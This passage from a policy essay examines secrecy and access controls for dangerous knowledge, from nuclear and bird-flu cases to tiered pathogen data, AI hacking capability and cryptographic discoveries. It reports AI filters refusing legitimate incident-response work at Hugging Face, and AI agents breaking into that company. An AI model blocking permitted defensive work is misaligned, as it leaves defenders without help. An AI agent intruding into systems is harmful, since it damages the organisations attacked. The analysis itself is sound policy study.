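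A secret project in the 1960s tested how much this secrecy could achieve. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked a few young physicists to design a bomb using only unclassified literature. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might get the bomb next. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, the physicists could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

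They began in 1964 and had a final design by the end of 1966. A Livermore weapons designer later told them that the design would have produced an explosion of roughly the same order as Hiroshima's.

Nobody built the device, so the result needs some caution. Two reviewers wrote a critique, which the government has heavily redacted, and the Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted the physicists' confidence. The participants were also in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, used the laboratory's computers, and knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime physicists had not known. Even so, the experiment suggests that a country with a few very good physicists could get a long way toward designing a bomb without any secret information.

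Lack of material was a much bigger obstacle. The experiment's final report estimated that the plants needed to make plutonium would cost about $60 million in 1960s money, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. This supports Oppenheimer's post-war preference for controlling materials more than knowledge.

Secrecy may still have made the work slower or less reliable for others. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the historian Alex Wellerstein said it was easy to doubt that countless tiny redactions affect the spread of nuclear weapons much either way, but he saw some value in protecting explicit technical information. When the Department of Energy released the experiment's records, it removed even the list of public books and papers the physicists had used. The list would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, since it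 would show a bomb designer what to read.

### The H-bomb article

The best-known test of the born-secret rule came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said that all his information came from unclassified sources. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before.

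Judge Robert Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might open the way to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He stopped it, adding that the public did not need the technical details to debate nuclear policy, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University.

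The secret came out anyway. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. The *Madison Press Connection* published another letter, by Charles Hansen, a private citizen. The government dropped the case a day later, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

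The lawsuit probably drew far more attention to the article than a small magazine could have attracted. It also gave opponents of the secrecy a reason to show that they could work out the same information. A ban on publication therefore does little to contain information that several outsiders can put together from public sources. But the case doesn't show that publication was harmless, or that it helped anyone get a bomb. A country that wanted a hydrogen bomb would still have needed an enormous weapons programme.

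The government dropped the case before the appeal court decided whether the born-secret rule was constitutional, and the rule is still in force. Zhang and Henderson think it could apply to AI. If people can retrieve nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, the weights themselves might be born secret. With a closed model, a filter could block the secrets, so perhaps only an answer that got past the filter would be born secret. They also question whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct it.

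Secrecy also makes the models harder to test, since a private company does not know which answers are secret. To deal with this, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, on a tool to detect dangerous nuclear conversations (Salem, 2025, *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool to flag potential nuclear weapons misuse*). A small developer of open models might struggle to get similar help.

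### Open unless classified

For the rest of science, American policy starts from a presumption of openness. In September 1985 the Reagan administration issued directive NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists would normally publish. Under the directive, these results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and it should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant.

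The government was worried at the time about losing technology to the Soviet Union. But a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open publication contributed little to the loss, because most of the technology got out by other routes. The directive cites this finding, so it rests on evidence about how technology was leaking as well as on a preference for openness.

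The directive has a significant exception in that other laws can still restrict unclassified research. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported academics' relief at the directive but argued that a careful reading revealed a loophole.

Classifying research or leaving it open makes clear to scientists whether they can share it. But having only these two options works badly for research that many people need and a few might misuse. If an agency classified a study of a dangerous virus, for example, foreign laboratories watching for that virus in the wild could not read the study.

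### Two papers about bird flu

That problem became urgent in 2011, after teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets as a rough model for people. About 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus hardly ever passed from one person to another, and the experiments suggested that this could change.

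The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. The members were unanimous and called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences, according to documents in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The recommendation was not binding, but the journals held the papers back.

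The government also promised to set up a secure way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They concluded that publishing a shortened version and sharing the rest selectively was "not viable" for these papers, because nobody had a system for choosing recipients around the world or making sure they kept the details secret. Some participants added that a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out the missing parts, since the methods were not new.

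The NSABB met again in March to consider revised papers, unpublished data on the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

The majority thought that neither paper would help anyone do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that the details could help countries watch for dangerous mutations, and that withholding them could damage the cooperation that pandemic preparedness depends on. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's viruses were about as dangerous as the original strain, so his paper would be directly useful to an attacker. They also doubted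 the benefits, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread.

In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), Collins accepted both recommendations. The two papers came out by June.

Too much changed between the two votes for the reversal to prove that secrecy in biology is futile. The papers were different, the board had new evidence, and the promised access system did not exist. The majority also did not accept that everything should be public, and said they would have to reconsider publication if a paper did show how to make a virus both lethal and airborne.

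The episode shows how hard such judgments are. Eighteen experts given the same papers and briefings could not agree on whether one of the papers was dangerous. Both sides agreed that the country urgently needed a way to share sensitive results with selected people, and that reviewers should spot such problems early in a project rather than when a paper is ready to print.

These cases are also a biased sample of attempts at secrecy, because failures may end up in court or in the newspapers while hardly anyone outside learns of the successes. Nobody can count the attackers who gave up because they lacked a piece of information, so the historical record is better evidence of how restrictions fail than of how much they achieve.

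### Sorting data by what a model could learn

In 2026, Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and their co-authors proposed biosecurity data levels meant to avoid some of these failures. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* recommends sorting data into five tiers before release. The test is whether the data are "reasonably anticipated to enable" an AI system to learn something dangerous. For the bird flu papers, the NSABB had instead asked what a human reader could do with the details.

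| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Conditions for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing on the levels below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Managed access, with records of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that might cause animal pandemics move between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Also proof of identity |
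| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Also approval of the particular use, inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Also screening of users in advance, with the closest monitoring |

Pannu told Axios that her concern here was specialised biology models, not the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), the specialised models need large, well-organised datasets, which are scarce for most of biology outside protein sequences and structures. Data that are expensive to produce and hard to find elsewhere are a better target for control than a bomb design that several outsiders could piece together.

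The proposal covers only new data, so everything already public would stay public. This avoids a futile attempt to recall old files, but the benefits would come slowly. According to a discussion on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026), American laboratories produce most of the data in the higher tiers. American rules could therefore cover much of it even before other countries joined.

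### Borrowed from medical privacy

The strictest controls come from medical research, which has long had to let scientists study patients' records without handing them over. A secure research environment (also called a trusted research environment) keeps the data in one place and brings the researcher's code to it:

1. The researcher proves who they are and signs an agreement about the purpose of the work.
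2. They submit code, which runs on isolated computers that hold the data.
3. A reviewer checks the results for anything that could expose a patient.
4. The researcher receives only the results that pass.

OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States work roughly like this. For virus data, the reviewer would also look for dangerous genetic sequences and laboratory instructions. The mass-casualty exception could so reuse much of the equipment and procedure already in place for the privacy exception.

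AI training makes this harder. A medical researcher usually wants a few averages or a graph, which a reviewer can check by eye, but an AI developer wants a trained model, which is in some sense a condensed version of the whole dataset. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* would therefore bar developers from taking out the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous data, so those models could never be open-weight. Existing secure environments also haven't hosted large training runs, which need far more computing power than most medical studies. Bloomfield and his co-authors therefore want Congress to fund a shared system for small laboratories.

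Supporters of open models could still benefit from keeping the most useful new data in secure environments. This would make it harder to restore a filtered model's knowledge of viruses, so developers could release such models with less worry. It would help only to the extent that the data already public were not enough to restore that knowledge, and for ESM-2 they were nearly enough.

Controls on pathogen data could also cause delays, as genetic privacy controls have. The NIH committees that decide who may use people's genetic data can take months, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and his co-authors want a new Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, with fixed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would also cover private laboratories, unlike many American research rules, which apply only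 to recipients of government grants.

Protecting data this way would reduce researchers' privacy. The proposed controls at BDL-3 include software that recognises people by how they type and move the cursor, but only after tracking each person for months. BDL-4 adds facial recognition. Such monitoring may be reasonable for a few very dangerous datasets, but it is a good reason to keep the upper tiers small.

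### Which data matter?

Bloomfield and his co-authors are unsure that they have put the right data in the right tiers, and they call the scheme a set of hypotheses for further testing. It mainly assumes that a model learns abilities closely related to the data it trains on. They expect the greatest danger from functional data, which record what a virus does in an experiment, such as how tightly a mutated protein binds to a human cell. Cells and bodies are so complicated that a genetic sequence alone may not reveal how a virus will behave.

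There is already evidence against relying too heavily on strict controls on functional data. Several models predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If larger models could learn most of the dangerous properties that way, these controls would protect much less than expected. Governments would then have to consider restricting the sequences themselves, which would be far more disruptive because laboratories constantly share them to track outbreaks. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise their tiers of data controls in that case. The obvious test is to train similar models with and without each kind of data, as Maiwald and colleagues did for viral proteins.

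The wording of the test is another weakness. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* criticises American research policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because the standard is vague and the people applying it are often not experts. Yet the paper's own tiers use the same phrase. It proposes that the Pathogen Data Board turn each tier into precise rules that name the virus families, kinds of data and quantities covered. That would be an improvement, though precise rules are easier to evade and go out of date faster.

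Pannu argues for acting despite these doubts because experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, so it is worth preventing the worst outcomes without knowing when they might come. This is a fair argument for restrictions that impose little burden and can be reversed, but a weaker one for burdensome restrictions, since the same uncertainty means they might protect the wrong data.

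### Access to biological AI tools

Restricting data does not settle who should use the models trained on it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, proposes four levels of risk. The checks at each level depend on whether people want to download the whole model or use it through an API.

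| Risk level | Example | To download the model | To use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | No checks | No checks |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, not validated in experiments | Identity and a relevant affiliation | No checks |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Also a reason to use the tool | Identity and a relevant affiliation |
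| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Also a specific project that requires it | Identity, affiliation and a reason |

The checks become stricter as the risk rises. At level 2 an institutional email address may be enough. At level 3 someone might call the applicant or look at their publications, and at level 4 they would check the funding and the project plan. Using an API reduces the checks by one level because the developer can still watch for misuse. An API can also help people who have neither the computers nor the expertise to run the model themselves.

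Under NTI's framework, only level 1 models could be fully open, so many general-purpose biology models would no longer qualify even though Carter and Butchello rate their risk as low. Bloomfield and his co-authors leave most data in the open tier, but NTI's framework could restrict even a model trained entirely on public data. Someone who wants a narrow mass-casualty exception might accept the controls at levels 3 and 4 but reject those at level 2.

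The checks could also keep out legitimate researchers. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour researchers at established institutions over those at new or poor ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria. One expert they interviewed wanted a person rather than software to judge applications. Another thought some scientists would be afraid to identify themselves in case their research interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

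Academic incentives are a further obstacle. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, who serves on academic promotion committees, praises NTI's framework but says it overlooks these incentives. It took years to persuade such committees to give credit for open-source software, and most would not give similar credit for a model that people must apply to use. The laboratory would also have to pay to run the service. Many journals and funders require scientists to publish their data and tools openly, which makes restricted work harder to publish.

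Some of these arrangements already exist, though. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, but gives the weights only to non-commercial users. A study in *Science* tested whether AI-designed sequences could get past the checks on DNA orders, and Microsoft and an international biosecurity organisation set up tiered access to its sensitive data and tools. This tiered access is close to what the American government promised for the bird flu papers but could not provide. One study is much easier to manage than a whole field, but the case shows that a major journal will now publish research without making all of it public.

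### The test of January 2020

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) suggest that during an outbreak, expert panels could lift the restrictions imposed under biosecurity data levels. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, Turner asks whether a panel could have done so in time at the start of 2020.

Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January, when China had reported only a few dozen cases. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates well before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March.

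Under the proposed tiers, the genome alone would probably have been BDL-1 data. The experiments on mutations in its spike protein would have been BDL-3 or BDL-4. The effect of the exemption would then have depended on what triggered it:

| Trigger for lifting the restrictions | Date | Days after the genome became public |
|---|---|---|
| First public genome of a new human virus | 10 January | 0 |
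| WHO declares an international health emergency | 30 January | 20 |
| WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic | 11 March | 61 |

Waiting until the outbreak was called a pandemic would have been too slow. Even a 20-day delay matters when cases double every few days. A panel could in theory have acted sooner, but it would have had to decide that an outbreak of a few dozen cases was "significant", possibly before its members had met. The bird flu review took about four months from the first recommendation to the final decision, with no epidemic under way.

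An automatic rule would be faster. Governments could make data on any new virus found in people public by default and let the panel restrict particular datasets later. But if the outbreak faded, as most do, detailed experiments on a dangerous virus would stay public for good. An intermediate rule could release the genome immediately, since diagnostic tests depend on it, and give already approved laboratories instant access to data from the riskier experiments. That would probably suit vaccine companies, but a hospital laboratory in the city where the outbreak began might not get that data unless it had been approved beforehand.

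The exemption also has a gap that a faster panel would not fix. As *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* describes it, the exemption covers data on the pathogen causing the outbreak. It would not clearly cover earlier work on the pathogen's relatives, and some of that work could be in the upper tiers by the next pandemic. Vaccine designers would need access to it before the outbreak started. Moderna and its partners at the NIH were able to settle on the design of their vaccine within days of seeing the genome because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses, especially the one that causes MERS.

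## Whether cyberattack and codebreaking capabilities belong in the exception

The first Covid vaccines took nearly a year to reach the public, while a software company can often fix a flaw within hours or days. Many people who would withhold research on dangerous viruses therefore see no need to withhold hacking tools or AI models that are good at hacking.

Cyberattacks have also killed far fewer people than epidemics. In 2024 criminals disabled the computer systems of a company that processed blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later found that the resulting delay in testing had contributed to a patient's death. An attack on a region's power or water could kill many more people, but no known cyberattack has done so. Under OpenAI's framework a cyberattack could count as severe for its economic damage alone, but a strict mass-casualty exception would cover only attacks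 that kill many people.

### Attack and defence with the same tool

An AI model that finds software flaws can help the software's maker repair them and help criminals break in. The balance between attack and defence depends on which side gains more.

Defenders can search their own code for flaws before they sell it, and one patch protects every customer who installs it. But an attacker needs only one flaw that one victim has not patched. Each patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed.

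The signatories of the July 2026 letter expected broad access to help defenders, while Amodei thought it could just as easily help attackers and wanted to settle the question with tests. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders. According to The Next Web, he told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

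The WannaCry attack of May 2017 supports Papadatos. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March, but WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed the patch, and it disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England. Hospitals often have good reasons to install patches slowly. A scanner may stay in use long after its maker stops updating it, and staff cannot easily switch off a machine that patients depend on.

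Writing a patch is only part of defending against a cyberattack, just as designing a vaccine is only part of defending against a disease. Patches still have a big advantage over vaccines, because they cost almost nothing to copy and don't need clinical trials. But that advantage is much smaller for a hospital scanner than for a phone that updates automatically.

Testing before release can answer only part of Amodei's question. Testers can measure how often a model finds a flaw and how often it writes a correct repair, but not how quickly hospitals will install the repairs. The same model might help defenders more at a large bank and attackers more at a rural clinic.

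### The investigation at Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruders had done, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff first tried leading closed models through an API. Their requests contained large amounts of real attack code, and the providers blocked them because their filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, Fortune (2026) reported.

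The staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on their own computers. With AI, they finished in hours work that would usually have taken days, and the passwords and other credentials in the log never left the company.

The episode is good evidence that filters can obstruct defenders when they urgently need help. It is weaker evidence for the July letter's claim that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI's agents ran partly on a then-unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas GLM-5.2 was months behind the leading closed models. For reading the log, finding a model that would not block the request mattered more to Hugging Face than having a leading model. A closed model might also have worked if its provider had approved Hugging Face in advance, but the attack data would then have gone to that provider.

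Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but it wrote that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

David Sacks went further, saying he saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. He said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical flaws that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This is a good argument for letting closed models repair software, but a weaker one for letting them attack it, because the Chinese models were not yet as good at attacking software.

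### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the difference in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It used two kinds of test:

- Seventy short tasks covered particular skills, such as finding flaws or working out how a program functions. The easiest were suitable for a technically minded beginner and the hardest for someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.
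- In a longer test, models had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers without human help. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs.

AISI then looked for an earlier closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
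| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models. AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which supports the four-month figure.

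AISI is less confident in the network results because it used fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may have got stuck through bad planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. Nobody was watching the networks for intruders, which probably makes all the models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-defended company but need not distort the gap between them. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

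The gap between open and closed models can also change. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not assume that open models will repeat these jumps on the same schedule, but if they did, they would catch up between August and November.

*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that in mid-August Z.AI said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, warning that the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release them right away. Kimi K3, by contrast, scored less than half as high as leading closed models on a test of top-level hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the low score. That would make sense, since a model trained on another model's answers learns little about tasks the other model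 refuses to do.

### Using the delay to repair software

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have equally capable models without safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. In their letter, they called this period the "defenders' window", as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had also signed the July letter in favour of open weights. The two positions are compatible, but the August warning implies that defenders need time as well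 as good models.

Most of that time can pass before a hospital has anything to install. If software makers wait 30 days for access to a new closed model, spend 30 days using it to find flaws in their software and take 14 days to write the repairs, 74 days will have passed.

| Gap between closed and open models | Days in total | Days left to install repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 300 | 226 |
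| 7 months | 210 | 136 |
| 4 months | 120 | 46 |

The gap shrinks by 60% between the top and bottom rows, but the time for installation shrinks by 80%. A hospital that updates its machines every three months would be ready in time with a seven-month gap but might not be with a four-month one.

A developer can give software makers more time to repair flaws by working with them before a general release. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with partners including Microsoft, Google and Apple to use AI to find and repair software flaws. It later expanded the project to about 200 organisations. Within weeks they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. Someone still has to check and repair each one, and volunteers maintain a lot of widely used software.

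Distillation can shorten the delay by bringing Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, as Amodei argues, and stealing a closed model's weights would end the delay for that model at once. Low prices also help attackers. At advertised prices, a long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek 71 times for the price of one Opus run. If each run independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 71 would succeed is 1 − 0.95^71, or about 97%.

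The 5% figure is hypothetical, and repeated attempts do not help with a step that the model can never complete. A real company might also notice dozens of attempted break-ins. Even so, a cheap model can be more useful to an attacker than one would expect from its average score.

### One model for two groups of users

Anthropic bases access on who the user is. In its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, it offered the same underlying model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, releasing the model broadly but at first limiting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*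 (2026).

The provider can adjust such a line as it learns more, and it can close the account of an approved user who turns out to be an attacker. But the line can also shut out legitimate defenders, as happened to Hugging Face with an earlier Fable model. A company under attack has no time to apply for access, and the volunteers who maintain a small but widely used program may not look like a cybersecurity organisation.

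A developer cannot draw this line with open weights, so Z.AI's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was only a temporary restriction. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. Two weeks may be enough to repair a few urgent flaws in popular software, but it is far too short for most hospitals to patch their systems.

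### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. If someone finds a fast solution, a small repair may not help, and everyone may have to switch to a system based on a different problem. A switch to new systems, called post-quantum cryptography, is already under way because large quantum computers, once they exist, could break much of today's encryption. American and British officials had aimed to complete the change by the start of 2031, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

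Codebreaking is closer to the privacy exception than most hacking is, because encryption protects medical records and private messages. Some of the harm is also impossible to repair, because better encryption won't protect copies of data that adversaries already have. The US National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Codebreaking could also threaten lives. Computers use related mathematics to check that software updates are genuine, so someone who could defeat that check could send hospitals a harmful update.

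Publishing an attack is easiest to justify when nobody relies on the system yet. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system. ITWeb reports that the attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the American standards process the next day. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, since the world was still choosing its new systems.

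Anthropic was more cautious in November, when unreleased Claude models found a theoretical attack on problems related to two of the new standards. The company showed drafts of the papers to the US government and outside cryptographers before publishing them on 30 November. The attack would need a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*. A review group of 21 cryptographers recommended continuing the switch to the new standards.

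By then rumours had spread that AI had broken the internet's encryption. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, quotes a critic who blamed Anthropic's weeks of secrecy for the panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, instead wishes commentators had waited for the disclosure. In hindsight the secrecy achieved little, but it was reasonable to have outsiders check that the result was harmless before publishing it.

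OpenAI and Anthropic announced a separate, more serious set of discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had independently found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today, but that there was no immediate threat to the public. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

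The NSA had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI cryptography research or confine it to small teams working closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. VandeHei adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused. The joint statement appeared to confirm that testing was continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

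*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser 2026) distinguishes careful disclosure from slower research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports giving defenders time to respond before a dangerous result becomes public. But she argues that adversaries can make the same discoveries, and that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

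Her distinction is useful, though a pause has one advantage over secrecy, since nobody can steal a result that nobody has found. But a pause also keeps defenders from learning what they need to replace. These discoveries prompted the government to call for a faster switch, and OpenAI and Anthropic moved their own switches from several years away to the first half of 2027. That seems a good reason to continue the research under tight security.

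### Secrecy with a deadline

Security researchers have long used a compromise called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw first tells the software's maker privately. The maker writes a repair, and the finder publishes the details after an agreed period. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, normally gives makers 90 days to release a repair. If the maker meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that customers can install the repair. If not, the team publishes anyway. The threat of publication gives the maker a reason to hurry, and publication lets other researchers check the work and look for similar flaws.

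| Case | What people withheld | Who had it first | When others could have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaw | Technical details | The maker | Usually within months |
| GLM-5.3 | Model weights | Vetted security partners | After two weeks |
| November cryptography papers | The papers | Outside cryptographers and the US government | Within weeks |
| Mythos | A form of the model for specialist work | Approved organisations | No date announced |
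| December weaknesses | The weaknesses and methods | The two companies and the US government | No date announced |

A disclosure deadline suits most software flaws because the reason for keeping them secret weakens as people install patches. The same reasoning supports a temporary rather than permanent exception for many hacking abilities. A model that could shut down hospitals or power grids faster than anyone could protect them would justify a longer delay.

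Cryptography is harder because no single maker can fix a mathematical weakness. The nearest precedent is from 2008, when Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. He told the main software makers in secret, and they released fixes together in July. Kaminsky had hoped to keep the details private for about a month, but they leaked within two weeks. The December warning carries a similar risk because it revealed to every rival codebreaker that there was something to find, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense.

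Sharing such secrets with the NSA is also awkward, because the agency could use a weakness to spy instead of helping to remove it. WannaCry spread with a hacking tool that had reportedly been stolen from the NSA, which had kept the underlying flaw secret for years. In December 2026, however, the agency publicly urged a rapid switch to new encryption. A deadline for publishing the weaknesses would give outsiders some assurance that the NSA could not keep them for its own use indefinitely.

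Setting that deadline would be difficult. Publishing in mid-2027 would suit OpenAI and Anthropic but might expose hospitals and small governments that still expected to have until 2031. Waiting until 2031 would be safe only if nobody else found the same weaknesses first. AISI's estimate does not cover mathematics, but if open models trail by a similar four to seven months there, anyone might be able to rediscover the weaknesses well before most organisations have switched.

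## How laws, licences and export rules define the exceptions

Legislators have to write rules before they know what anyone will discover or build, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could decide what to do about their cryptographic discoveries after making them. American states, the European Union, China and people who write software licences have all tried to write such rules for AI models, and they set the limits in different places.

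### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

California's first attempt, the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have forbidden developers to release a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included the creation or use of a CBRN weapon that results in "mass casualties", which the bill did not quantify, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause either mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024).

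Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online library of AI laws, replaces "mass casualties" with numbers. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

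- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, Senate bill *S. 8828*, uses the same definition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

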